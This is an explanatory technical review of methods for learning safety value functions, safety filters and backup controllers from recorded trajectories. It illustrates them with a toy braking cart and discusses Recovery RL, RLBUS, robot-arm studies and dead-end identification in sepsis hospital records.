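# Learning safety value functions and backup controllers from recorded trajectories

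## What is being learned, and why recorded data make it hard

A safety value function estimates, for every situation a machine can be in, how well the machine can still avoid failure. A backup controller is the policy that takes over when that estimate falls too low. Engineers pair the two with a task controller they cannot fully trust, such as a learned driving policy or a robot's planner. The task controller operates the machine, and the backup acts only when the next proposed action would be unsafe.

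The idea comes from control theory, where a method called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis computes the score from the equations of motion, usually on a grid of states. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) puts the practical limit at about six. With a hundred grid points per variable, six variables make a trillion cells. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a policy by trying actions and observing what follows, avoids the grid. But the program has to fail to learn about failures, and on a real machine those failures are crashes. Researchers are therefore interested in learning from recorded trajectories, which are logs that people or older controllers have already produced. No new data can be added to these logs during training.

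The state, s, is everything about the system that affects what happens next. An action, a, is what the controller does in that state, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The failure set contains the states that count as failures, such as a collision or a fall. A log is a list of transitions, each with a state, an action, the next state and a failure label. The behaviour policy is the policy, human or machine, that produced the log.

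### Not failing yet, and being able to avoid failure

A cart rolls towards a wall. Its state is (d, v), the distance to the wall and the speed, which both start as whole numbers. At each step the cart either coasts, which keeps its speed, or brakes, which lowers its speed by 1. It then moves forward by its new speed, and the wall stops it at d = 0. The safety margin is ℓ = d − 0.5, which is negative only when the cart touches the wall.

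At (1, 2) the margin is +0.5, so the cart has not failed, but it can no longer avoid the wall. Full braking lowers its speed to 1, and it still moves forward by 1 and hits the wall. Coasting also ends in a collision. At (2, 2) the cart has the same speed but one more unit of room, so it can still stop in time. Braking takes it to (1, 1), and braking again takes it to (1, 0), where it stops with half a unit to spare.

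Lost states can be far from the wall. From (6, 4) the margin is 5.5, yet even the hardest possible braking leads to (3, 3), then to (1, 2), then into the wall. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, call such states doomed to fail, meaning that every available action eventually leads to failure. The remaining states make up the viable set. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the states from which the controller can keep the system out of the failure set indefinitely. Other papers call this set the "viability kernel" or "feasible region".

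Braking the cart from speed v takes v(v − 1)/2 units of distance, so a state is viable exactly when d is larger than that. Real systems rarely have such a formula. The failure labels in a log mark only the moments when the cart touches the wall, so a learner has to work backwards from those moments to determine whether (1, 2), (3, 3) and (6, 4) are viable.

### The safety value and its recursion

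Each policy produces a future path from s, and each path has a smallest margin. The safety value V(s) is the largest of these smallest margins. A negative value means that no policy can keep the system safe from s, while a positive value means that at least one can and gives the smallest margin under the best policy. For the cart, V(1, 2) = −0.5 and V(2, 2) = +0.5.

Searching over whole futures is hopeless for anything bigger than the cart, but the value obeys a one-step rule:

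V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) }

where s′ is the state that follows s under action a. The worst margin on a path is either the present one or the worst one still to come, and the controller chooses the action that makes the latter as large as possible. At (2, 2) the present margin is 1.5, braking leads to a state worth 0.5 and coasting leads to one worth −0.5, so V = min{1.5, 0.5} = 0.5. With the first action held fixed, the same score becomes Q(s, a) = min{ ℓ(s), V(s′) }.

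The true value satisfies this equation, but so do other functions. When the cart is at rest at (1, 0), its next state is also (1, 0), so the equation reduces to V = min{0.5, V}, which holds for any V up to 0.5. A function equal to −0.5 at every state solves the equation for the whole cart problem, but it implies that failure is unavoidable from every state. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025) point out in *V-OCBF*, a method that learns barrier functions from logs, that any sufficiently low constant is a false solution of this kind. The problem also arises in practice. Castellano and colleagues trained a network on a similar undiscounted equation with a safe-or-unsafe score. They report that supplying some states known in advance to be safe helped stop the network from classifying every state as unsafe.

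The usual repair is the discounted recursion of Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*:

V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) }

with γ a number slightly below 1. Hsu and colleagues read γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ it ends on the spot and only the present margin counts.

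The discounted equation has a single solution because its right-hand side is a contraction, meaning that applying it to any two candidate scores shrinks the largest gap between them. The minima and maxima never widen this gap, and the factor γ shrinks it. Repeated passes therefore converge to the same function from any starting point. Without the discount, the gap can persist forever. At the resting state (1, 0), the discounted equation's only solution is 0.5, which is the correct value.

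The discounted score approaches the true one as γ approaches 1. At (1, 2), where the true value is −0.5, the discounted score is 0.5 − γ, which gives −0.4 for γ = 0.9 and −0.49 for γ = 0.99. The error grows when the failure is further away, and some later methods are designed to remove it. But discounting makes ordinary reinforcement learning usable. Fisac and colleagues learned safe sets and policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables, three times as many as a grid can handle in practice.

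All of this assumes that an action has one definite result. In a noisy system, almost every state has some chance of failure under any policy, and Ganai and colleagues note that the expected worst margin then gives little information about a strict safety requirement. Methods for noisy systems tend to use the probability of failure instead.

### What a log can and cannot show

The recursion takes the maximum over every action available to the cart, but a log seldom contains them all. Suppose an inattentive driver coasted on every recorded visit to (2, 2), and the cart hit the wall each time. A learner that uses only these transitions gives (2, 2) the value −0.5. This is a false alarm, because the state is viable and braking there would have saved the cart. If the driver also coasted at (1, 2), no training rule can use the log to distinguish the two states without a further assumption about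 what braking does.

Offline work involves three values that are easy to confuse. The behaviour value, V^β, is the value of the policy that produced the log, averaged over the actions that policy takes. The best supported value, V^D, is the maximum over only the actions that the behaviour policy chooses with positive probability. The true optimum, V*, is the maximum over all actions the machine can take. At each state V^β ≤ V^D ≤ V*, and the cart example shows how far apart they can be.

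| State and log | V^β | V^D | V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2): every run coasts | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| (2, 2): nine runs in ten coast, one brakes to a stop | −0.4 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| (3, 2): half the runs coast and crash; half brake, coast once, then brake to a stop | 0 | +0.5 | +1.5 |

In the middle row, a learner that fits the average result classifies the state as doomed, even though the log contains a run that survives it. Tayal and colleagues note that if their recursion omits the maximum and regresses on the recorded actions alone, the result describes the behaviour policy and marks too small a region as safe. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) likewise distinguishes the region in which one policy stays safe from the largest region in which some policy can stay safe.

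The best supported value can also exceed anything that a single recorded run achieved. For example, one run might brake at (2, 2), reach (1, 1) and then coast into the wall, while another starts at (1, 1) and brakes to a halt. No recorded run from (2, 2) avoids the wall, but the recursion still finds the correct value of +0.5 by stitching, which means joining the braking step of the first run to the second run.

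Work on ordinary rewards shows most clearly how much stitching matters. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) compared its method with one that evaluates the behaviour policy and improves on it once. The comparison used four medium and large simulated mazes, for which the logs hold few or no good complete routes. The one-step method scored at most 0.3 on any maze, while Implicit Q-Learning, which can stitch, scored between 39.6 and 71.2. These scores measure reaching a goal rather than avoiding a wall, but both tasks use the same backward recursion.

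### False optimism, and the expectile loss

So V^D is a sensible target, though V* would be better. One could try to estimate V* by taking the maximum of the learned score over all actions, since a neural network returns a number even for actions missing from the data.

Taking the maximum over estimated scores favors actions whose scores are too high. Suppose the cart's brake has ten settings, from off to full. At (1, 2), none of them helps, and each has a true value of −0.5. Suppose also that the network's score for each setting has an independent random error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.4. Each estimate is unbiased, but the largest of the ten errors averages about 0.62, so the maximum score averages about +0.12 and the doomed state looks viable. The recursion then carries this error back to earlier states. Hard braking at (3, 3) leads to (1, 2), so (3, 3) inherits the positive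 score, and (6, 4) inherits it from (3, 3).

In ordinary reinforcement learning, overrating an action tends to correct itself, because the program tries the action, crashes, and lowers the score. A program learning from a fixed log can't try the action, so the mistake remains. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on the field, traces the difficulties of such methods to distributional shift, a mismatch between the data and the situations in which a learner uses its estimates, and notes that the problem is milder when new data keep arriving. Safety scores have the same problem. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* that searching the whole action space makes the learned hazard too low. For a safety filter, underestimating hazard is worse than overestimating it, because a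 false alarm reduces performance, whereas scoring a doomed state as safe lets the crash go ahead.

A learner therefore needs something close to the best recorded action without asking about unrecorded ones. The common remedy is the expectile loss, which Kostrikov and colleagues brought into offline learning. For each recorded pair of state and action, let u = Q(s, a) − V(s), and fit V by minimising the average of

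L(u) = |τ − 1(u < 0)| · u²

where 1(u < 0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5 this is ordinary squared error and V settles at the mean. With τ = 0.9, as *GAS* (2026) spells out in an appendix, recorded values above the current estimate get a weight of 0.9 and those below it a weight of 0.1, so the estimate moves up. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best action that the data support. That is V^D, and the loss never evaluates an action outside the log.

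The setting of τ matters more than that limit suggests. Go back to the log in which one run in ten brakes at (2, 2), so that a tenth of the recorded values are +0.5 and the rest are −0.5. An exact fit gives these results:

| τ | Fitted V(2, 2) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.00 |
| 0.95 | +0.18 |
| 0.99 | +0.42 |

The sign changes at τ = 0.9, and in general where τ equals one minus the share of runs that brake. If one run in a hundred had braked, the state would look doomed until τ passed 0.99. These numbers follow from a formula that Wang and Zhang (2026) derive for yes-or-no labels in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.7 for simulated walking tasks and 0.9 for mazes, and caution that a larger τ makes the optimisation harder. A network also shares information between neighbouring states, so a real fit will not follow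 the table exactly. Still, rare rescues are the most important events for a safety learner to detect, and a moderate τ can average them out.

Noise can make a loss that favours the best recorded outcomes overestimate safety. If a patch of rough floor occasionally stops a coasting cart short of the wall, for example, such a loss would rate coasting as safer than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues avoid this by fitting two functions, Q and V. They fit Q by ordinary squared error, which averages over the random outcomes of each action, and apply the expectile only to V, across actions. For safety, the target for Q becomes the discounted expression (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), V(s′) }, and training alternates between the two fits.

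The expectile loss cannot supply an action that nobody recorded. If every run coasts at (2, 2), the fitted value is −0.5 at every τ.

### Safety filters and backup policies

A safety filter uses the learned score to check the task policy's actions before they reach the machine. When the task policy proposes an action a in state s, the filter computes Q(s, a) and compares it with a threshold. If the score is high enough, the machine executes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses an action, ideally the one with the highest Q.

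Suppose the cart's task policy always coasts and the threshold is 0. At (4, 2), coasting leads to (2, 2) and has Q = 0.5, so the filter allows it. At (2, 2), coasting has Q = −0.5, so the backup brakes instead, and the cart stops in time. With a threshold of 1, the filter intervenes earlier, at (4, 2), where braking has Q = 2.5. The higher threshold leaves more room for errors in the learned Q but interrupts the task policy sooner.

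With an exact score, checking one step at a time is enough, because every action that passes leads to a viable state, from which the backup can keep the system safe for good. This holds only if the score and the backup match. Suppose that Q assumes full braking but the installed backup brakes only halfway, lowering the speed by 0.5 per step. From (2, 2) the cart then moves to a distance of 0.5 and from there into the wall, although V(2, 2) is positive. A high score means that some policy can avoid failure, so the installed backup must be that policy or one nearly as good. *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) therefore learns the score and the backup together. Filters built on control barrier functions differ slightly in that they look for the smallest correction to the proposed action.

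The expectile loss keeps unrecorded actions out of training, but at run time the filter must still score them when the task policy proposes them. A backup that searches all actions for the highest Q also repeats the search that caused the false optimism. One defence is to train the backup to imitate the recorded actions, giving some more weight than others. Kostrikov and colleagues use a weight that grows exponentially with Q(s, a) − V(s), which keeps the policy near the recorded actions. Keswani and colleagues object that the exponential also magnifies errors in the scores, so a few overrated transitions can dominate the training.

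Hsu and colleagues take a more cautious approach, treating the learned policy as untrusted and adding a supervisor that checks the predicted outcome of each action before allowing it. This restores a guarantee of zero violations, but the supervisor needs a reliable model of the system, which a team with only recorded data usually lacks.

### Safety at each state, or a limit on average cost

Much of the literature on safe reinforcement learning instead assigns a cost to each violation and looks for the policy with the highest reward whose expected total cost stays below a limit. This framework, the constrained Markov decision process, carries over easily to recorded data.

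A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still crash from states where it could have stayed safe. Suppose that 95 of 100 runs start far from the wall and never get near it, while the other five start at (2, 2), where the policy could stop but always coasts and crashes. If a crash costs 1, the average cost is 0.05, which meets a limit of 0.05. A separate value for each state would show that the policy always crashes from (2, 2), which the average does not reveal.

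Zheng and colleagues explain why setting the limit on total cost to zero works poorly with learned scores. Total cost is never negative, so a safe state must score exactly zero, but a network with small errors will rarely output exactly zero, and someone has to decide whether 0.003 means safe. A signed margin puts the boundary in the middle of the scale, with viable cart states at +0.5 or more and doomed ones at −0.5, which leaves room for errors on both sides. Ganai and colleagues add that a nonzero limit requires tuning or prior knowledge of the task.

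Expected cost is still the natural measure for harms that add up, such as wear or energy use, and it handles noise without any change. The state-by-state aim suits failures that nobody would accept in exchange for any benefit, but papers that pursue it often report their results as average cost. Keswani and colleagues and Wang and Zhang both learn which states are viable, then test their policies on DSRL, a public benchmark for safe offline learning. The main result in both papers is that average cost stays within the limit on every task. A policy can meet that limit even if it fails every time from some states.

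## A risk estimate and a recovery policy from recorded failures: Recovery RL

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) presented an early method for training both the score and the backup from recorded failures. Researchers now use it mainly as a baseline, and newer designs have replaced both its risk estimate and its way of training the backup. Its layout is still in use: a learned risk estimate determines when control switches between a task policy and a backup, which the paper calls the recovery policy.

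Recovery RL uses recorded failures to reduce the number of crashes while the robot learns its task by trial and error, so it is not purely offline.

### From recorded failures to a switching rule

The log has to contain failures, so the researchers produced them on purpose. In simulated mazes, they placed a point robot at random positions and steered it into the nearest wall. In another task, a gripper has to pull a red block out from among other blocks without toppling any. The researchers guided the gripper towards the red block and added random noise to the controls once it was close. These recordings do not have to include successful attempts at the task.

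Next they fit a critic, a network that estimates the risk of an action. Let c be 1 if s is a failure and 0 otherwise. The risk satisfies

risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[ risk(s′, a′) ]

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the action that the current policy takes there, and E is the average over both. Training minimises the squared difference between the two sides on recorded transitions. A failure has risk 1, and the factor (1 − c) stops the recursion there, because the episode ends. A higher score is worse, which is the reverse of V and Q.

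With γ = 1, the risk would be the probability of ever failing. With a smaller γ, it also depends on how soon the failure comes. For one version of the block task, Recovery RL sets γ to 0.75 and the risk threshold to 0.25. Suppose the cart from the previous section used these settings at (15, 6), a doomed state. Full braking delays the collision until the fifth step, so its risk is 0.75⁵, or about 0.24, and the filter allows it. A 32% chance of hitting the wall on the next step would get the same risk value.

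The recursion also measures risk under the current policies, not the best available one, so a viable state can score as dangerous only because the recovery policy is still poor. A later method, *RECREG* (2026), defines its safe set by what a separately trained backup policy can achieve. Because a′ comes from the current policy and not from the log, pretraining also relies on scores for unrecorded actions, which can cause the false optimism described earlier. Thananjeyan and colleagues train two critics and use the higher of the two risks, but they leave more specialised offline methods to future work.

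The recovery policy learns to minimise the risk that the critic estimates, and Recovery RL presents two versions of it. The model-free version is a network trained by gradient descent to choose actions with lower estimated risk. The model-based version learns to predict the next state, simulates many sequences of actions, and picks the sequence with the lowest total estimated risk.

At run time, the critic serves as the safety filter, and the recovery policy takes over whenever the critic estimates that the proposed action's risk is above the threshold. The critic and both policies keep learning from the results.

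When the recovery policy intervenes, the task policy's training data record the outcome as if the task policy's proposed action had caused it. This teaches the task policy what follows from proposing a risky action. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed the block task. *SafeExplorer* (2026) accepts relabelling for off-policy methods such as Recovery RL, which can learn from any policy's data, but identifies it as a source of bias in on-policy methods, which learn only from the current policy's own actions.

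### What the log contributed

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks, with ten runs each: two navigation courses, two mazes (one with only camera images as input), and the block task with and without a moving obstacle. They also tested it on the da Vinci Research Kit, a cable-driven surgical robot, with three runs per method. The robot's arm had to come within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles, using only images from an overhead camera.

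The researchers scored each method by dividing its successes by its violations, after adding one to both. In simulation, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the best of five earlier methods. On the surgical robot, it was 3 times that of the better of two alternatives. The ratio grows quickly when violations are few, so it shows little about how safe the robot was in absolute terms. On the block tasks, the model-free version did much worse than the model-based one. The researchers suspect that planning made up for some of the critic's errors.

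Further tests on the block task separate the effect of the log from that of later learning. Performance fell sharply without pretraining on the recorded data, but much less when the critic and recovery policy were pretrained and then not updated. Most of the benefit on this task therefore came from the log. The researchers had recorded 20,000 transitions, but 1,000 were enough for good performance. Only 363 of the 20,000 contained a failure, so a set of 1,000 with the same proportion would contain about 18 failures.

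The researchers also counted how often the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred:

| Task | Recorded transitions | Of which failures | Recovery policy in control, model-free | Recovery policy in control, model-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 83% | 86% |
| Block task | 20,000 | 363 | 95% | 98% |
| Block task, moving obstacle | 20,000 | 896 | 55% | 27% |
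| Maze from images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 72% | 58% |
| Surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 0% | not run |

In the first maze and the basic block task, the critic flagged the danger before most failures. Either it did so too late or the recovery policy chose bad actions, and it is impossible to tell which from these counts. On the surgical robot, the critic missed the danger in every failure.

### When the backup shares the critic's errors

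The three main ways to obtain a backup policy are to train it to optimise the safety score, as in Recovery RL, to select it from recorded behaviour, and to design it by hand for a region already known to be safe.

Training the backup on the critic's score requires neither recorded rescues nor equations of motion. EigenSafe also trains its backup this way, while Wang and Zhang base theirs on cost. The weakness is that the backup shares the critic's errors.

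Suppose the cart is at (4, 3), where full braking would save it. Nobody recorded half braking, and the critic wrongly gives it a risk of 0.02, compared with 0.05 for full braking. A backup that minimises estimated risk will therefore brake by half. This takes the cart to (1.5, 2.5), where even full braking can't keep it from hitting the wall. Checking the backup's choice with the same critic would not help, because the backup chose the action to which that critic gives the lowest risk. The critic is more likely to catch a bad proposal from the task policy, which did not pick the action for its low estimated risk.

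A critic can be good at detecting danger but poor at identifying which action is safe. Bolla (2026) measured this difference in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, using simulated robot arms controlled by vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. At each decision the policy proposed 16 short action sequences, and a simulator labelled each one as safe or unsafe. Bolla trained critics on 46,202 of these decisions. Given one unsafe and one safe sequence from anywhere in the test data, the best critics gave the unsafe one the higher risk 86% of the time, and a critic with only the state as input did just as well. When both sequences came from the same decision, the critics that took actions into account ranked them correctly only 55 to 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

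Only 1,641 of the training decisions offered both safe and unsafe options, so the critics had few examples to learn the ranking from. An ordinary log contains even less information about the ranking, because it usually records one action per state.

The critic also needs data from the situations the backup puts the machine in. In one test of *FAITH* (2026), a learned safety filter, the safety rate was 99.98% when the training data included the backup's own runs. When runs of the filtered task policy replaced them, the rate averaged 84% and varied widely. In a second test, the same change lowered the rate from 100% to 98%. A team limited to a fixed log cannot collect such runs, because the log was recorded before the backup existed.

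*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) reports a similar weakness in a safety policy trained in simulation and then frozen. While a second policy learned to move a cart with a pole balanced on it, every mistake happened with the safety policy in control. Before a typical failure, the safety policy's critics disagreed strongly, which suggests that training had barely covered those states. The number of mistakes also depended heavily on the pretraining, ranging from none in three runs with one safety policy to more than 25 with the worst.

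### Backups copied from recorded rescues

Another option is to record people or scripts rescuing the robot and train the backup to imitate them. This backup stays close to actions that worked, but it may not handle kinds of trouble that nobody recorded. Two studies from 2026 tested recovery policies trained only on offline data, but in both the task policy kept learning by trial and error.

In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) recorded 120 scripted rescues for each of four simulated tasks, such as pushing a fragile object around a wall. They trained the recovery policy by imitation and then refined it on the same kind of recorded data. A learned simulator predicted whether the task policy would fail within the next few steps. The recovery policy and the simulator stayed fixed while the task policy practised for a million steps. On average, failures occurred in 43.6% fewer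 episodes than in the same practice without a backup, but each task still had between 879 and 3,393 episodes with a failure. On a real robot arm, failures over 50 episodes of practice fell by an average of 73.1% across three tasks.

Li and colleagues also swapped each part in turn. In a task where the robot hits a ball towards a goal, replacing the recovery policy with planning in the learned simulator raised the number of failed episodes from 879 to 2,023. Replacing the simulator-based risk estimate with Recovery RL's critic raised the number to 1,687. Both changes also increased average failures on the other three tasks, but on one of them the variation between runs was larger than the difference. They say, without giving figures, that keeping the recovery policy fixed made practice safer.

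*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) combines imitation with a critic's learned risk estimate. People steered the robot out of near-failures by remote control, producing 150 rescues for each simulated task and 200 for a real one. The recovery policy learned to lower the estimated risk while staying close to these recorded actions. This limits the errors the policy shares with the critic but does not remove them, because the policy's reward still comes from the critic. The critic also estimates how uncertain its prediction is, and the recovery policy takes over when either the risk or the uncertainty is too high.

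They tested the design on a robot arm learning to insert a USB plug, with three three-hour practice sessions per method:

| Method | Unsafe events per session | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No backup | 56 | 71% |
| Recovery policy, ordinary critic | 35 | 68% |
| Recovery policy, new critic, risk only | 32 | 66% |
| Recovery policy, new critic, risk and uncertainty | 15 | 83% |

The recovery policy is the same in the last three rows, so the drop from 32 unsafe events to 15 came from a better rule for when to use it. The critic still flagged only 57% of the unsafe runs when the objects and cable layouts around the socket were new. Shithil and Liu claim no guarantee against violations.

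### Backups with a known safe set: RLBUS

A backup designed by hand can come with a proof, and Rabiee and Safari (2025), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, show how to add a learned backup without losing that proof. Their method, RLBUS, starts from a few backup sets. Each is a small region with its own controller that keeps the system inside it forever. Engineers can often prove that a controller does this around a resting point by using standard stability theory. For the cart, one backup set contains the states where it stands still at least one unit from the wall.

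For a state x outside these sets, RLBUS simulates each backup policy j for a fixed time T and computes

h_j(x) = min{ smallest safety margin on the path, backup-set margin at time T }

where the backup-set margin is nonnegative only inside the set. If h_j(x) is nonnegative for at least one policy, the state is certified. The system can follow that policy for time T without failing and then stay in the backup set for good.

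RLBUS adds a neural network to the list of backup policies. Suppose the cart's only designed backup brakes by half, which can save the cart from (4, 2) but not from (2, 2). If the neural policy learns to brake fully, its simulated path from (2, 2) ends safely, and the certified region grows to include that state. If it coasts into the wall, its h is negative, but (4, 2) remains certified because of the designed backup. A bad neural policy can't shrink the certified region, so Rabiee and Safari can prove that the system stays safe however poor the network is.

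The proof requires knowledge that a log does not provide. The equations of motion must have the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the control input and f and g are known and smooth, with no noise or modelling errors. Engineers also need bounds on how fast the state and the safety margin can change, to ensure safety between the simulated time points, and the system must start in a certified state. Training also happens online, so the neural policy improves while the system runs under the filter's protection.

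Rabiee and Safari tested RLBUS on one simulated pendulum, with two state variables and two designed backups. The best position for the task lay outside the region that the designed backups could certify. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the pendulum violated the safety limits several times. With the two designed backups, it never violated them but could not reach the best position. With the neural backup, it still never violated them, and after 100 episodes the certified region included that position. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) applies a similar simulated check of several fallback policies to a rover among pedestrians and a quadrotor among virtual obstacles. It also assumes certified backups.

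Simple backups can work well when the simulation is exact. In Bolla's experiments, the full filter could choose among the policy's other proposals or use either of two hand-written motions, lifting the arm or lifting it away from the nearest object. For one policy on two sets of tasks, the full filter raised the safety rate by 11.5 and 23.5 percentage points, and a filter that used only the two motions came within 0.8 and 3.5 points of the full filter's rate. But when Bolla shifted the object positions in the simulation by a median of about 3 mm, the full filter lost 70% of its gain on the first set of tasks and 34% on the second.

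## Hospital records: finding states from which treatment can no longer help

Robotics researchers can test a learned backup by running it and counting the failures. Doctors cannot give intensive-care patients a doubtful treatment merely to improve a risk estimate, so researchers have to learn the estimate from records of past care. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) did this for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*. They looked for treatments to avoid, which requires less data than looking for the best treatment, as Killian told MIT News. Finding the best treatment would require data on alternatives that doctors rarely tried. A 2023 successor replaced their networks but kept their definitions and proof.

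### Dead-ends and the cap on risky treatments

A dead-end is a state from which the patient will die whatever treatments follow. It corresponds to the cart's doomed states, except that a patient may spend a random number of hours in dead-ends before dying. A state is not a dead-end if some course of treatment still offers even a 1% chance of recovery. A rescue state is one from which the right treatments are certain to lead to recovery, and many states are neither dead-ends nor rescue states.

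The method learns two value functions. Q_D uses a reward of −1 when the patient dies and 0 at every other step, so it lies between −1 and 0. Q_R uses a reward of +1 when the patient recovers and lies between 0 and 1. Neither uses a discount, so −Q_D(s, a), unlike Recovery RL's discounted risk, is the probability that the patient eventually dies after treatment a, given the best possible treatment from then on. Dropping the discount causes less trouble here than it did for the cart at rest, because every hospital stay ends.

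The recursion for Q_D is

Q_D(s, a) = E[ r + max over a′ of Q_D(s′, a′) ]

where r is the reward. If the patient dies at this step, the bracket equals −1. If the patient enters a dead-end, r is 0 but the next value is −1, so the bracket is again −1. Recovery makes it 0. For any other next state, it is minus the lowest risk of death that treatment can still achieve. Weighting these cases by their probabilities gives

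−Q_D(s, a) = F + P + M

where F is the probability of immediate death, P the probability of entering a dead-end, and M the probability of neither happening now but the patient dying later despite the best treatment.

Fatemi and colleagues want a treatment policy to meet a security condition: if F + P is at least λ, the policy should choose that treatment with probability at most 1 − λ. A treatment with an 80% chance of leading to death or a dead-end should get at most 20% of the choices. Nobody can compute F and P without already knowing where the dead-ends are. But M cannot be negative, so −Q_D is at least as large as F + P, and the rule

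π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

meets the condition for every λ. Here π(s, a) is the probability that the policy chooses a in state s. Suppose a treatment kills 20% of patients at once and sends 30% into a dead-end, while the other half reach states where the best care still loses one patient in ten. Then −Q_D = 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.55, and the cap is 45%.

The proof still holds when the estimated values are too low. The true value of any policy, even a poor one, gives a valid cap, so a team could use the value of the doctors' own policy and would only get a stricter rule. Overestimating a treatment's value breaks the proof, because it sets that treatment's cap too high.

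### Why the cap is not a backup controller

A backup controller has to choose an action, but the cap only limits how often a policy may choose each one. If one treatment carries no risk of death and another carries a 40% risk, a policy that follows the rule can still choose the riskier one 60% of the time.

For the sickest patients, the caps can rule out every policy. Suppose each of 25 treatments carries a 97% risk of death. Each can then be chosen with a probability of at most 3%, so the probabilities add up to at most 75% instead of the required 100%. In a dead-end, every cap is zero. A backup would have to act in these states.

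Picking the treatment with the highest Q_D would risk false optimism. Fatemi and colleagues present their method's output as a warning to doctors, who decide what to do next. In robotics terms, the method estimates the risk and the doctor serves as the backup controller.

### How early the flags appeared

The records came from MIMIC-III, a public database from one Boston hospital covering 2001 to 2012. The cohort had 19,611 sepsis patients, of whom 1,881 died. For each four-hour block, the data included 44 variables, such as blood pressure and lactate, and one of 25 treatments. Each treatment combined one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid with one of five dose levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

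A single block gives little information about how a patient's condition will change, so the researchers trained a recurrent network to predict the next block of measurements from the sequence of earlier measurements and treatments. They used the network's internal summary of 64 numbers as the patient's state. Two more networks learned Q_D and Q_R from three quarters of the patients, using a standard deep Q-learning algorithm with no special protection against unrecorded actions. Each training batch of 64 transitions included two extra deaths because deaths were rare.

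Fatemi and colleagues scored each state by its median value over the 25 treatments, which reduces the influence of extreme extrapolation errors. A state raised a red flag when the median Q_D was at most −0.25 and the median Q_R was at most 0.75. These criteria are much looser than the definition of a dead-end, which requires Q_D to be −1 for every treatment. Because they use medians, a state can raise a red flag even if 12 of the 25 treatments look safe. The extra deaths in training are another reason not to read −0.25 as a 25% chance of dying. The researchers also chose the thresholds from histograms of the test patients' scores, which probably inflates the results on those patients.

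The test set held 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died. The table gives the share with a red flag at each point before the end of the record, first for the state and then for the treatment that the doctors chose:

| Hours before the end | State flagged, died | State flagged, survived | Treatment flagged, died | Treatment flagged, survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
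| 48 | 2.7% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 24 | 10.6% | 0.1% | 12.2% | 0.6% |
| 12 | 14.7% | 0.2% | 12.8% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 17.8% | 0.2% | 13.4% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 22.0% | 0.3% | 20.1% | 0.5% |

Red flags were rare among survivors, but 78% of the patients who died also had none four hours before their records ended. Long-lasting red flags separated the groups more clearly, since about a third of the patients who died spent eight hours or more under one, compared with 0.5% of survivors. Among the patients who died, 89.3% had no flag in their first eight hours, so most did not appear to be beyond help when they arrived.

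From the flagged treatments, Fatemi and colleagues conclude that about 12% of the treatments given to the dying patients a day before death reduced their chances of survival. They also aligned the records of 151 patients at each patient's first flag, either red or a more sensitive yellow. The estimated values started to fall four to eight hours before that flag, just as doctors sharply increased both fluids and vasopressors. The treatments given scored well below the fifth-best of the 25 possible treatments, even for patients who recovered. They infer that better treatments were available and that the treatments chosen may have helped push some patients into dead-ends.

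### Estimating the worst outcomes

Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, aimed for earlier warnings. Their networks learn a distribution of possible outcomes for each treatment, rather than the average learned by the 2021 networks. To score a treatment, the method draws 1,000 samples from this distribution and averages the worst fraction α of them, which is called the conditional value at risk. This average can't exceed the average over all outcomes, so the cap remains valid and becomes stricter. A penalty during training also lowers the scores of treatments that the data do not support.

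They used a newer database from the same hospital, MIMIC-IV, with hourly data on 6,188 sepsis patients, 836 of whom died. On average, the new method raised flags 10 hours earlier than the old one. But it also flagged survivors earlier, so part of that lead comes from the new method being more sensitive in general.

A fairer comparison is the area under the ROC curve, which covers all thresholds. It is roughly the chance that the method rates a patient who died as riskier than one who survived, so guessing would score 0.5. The 2021 method scored 0.66 and the new one 0.79. Either change alone achieved most of this gain, since adding only the penalty to the old method gave 0.77, as did learning distributions without the penalty.

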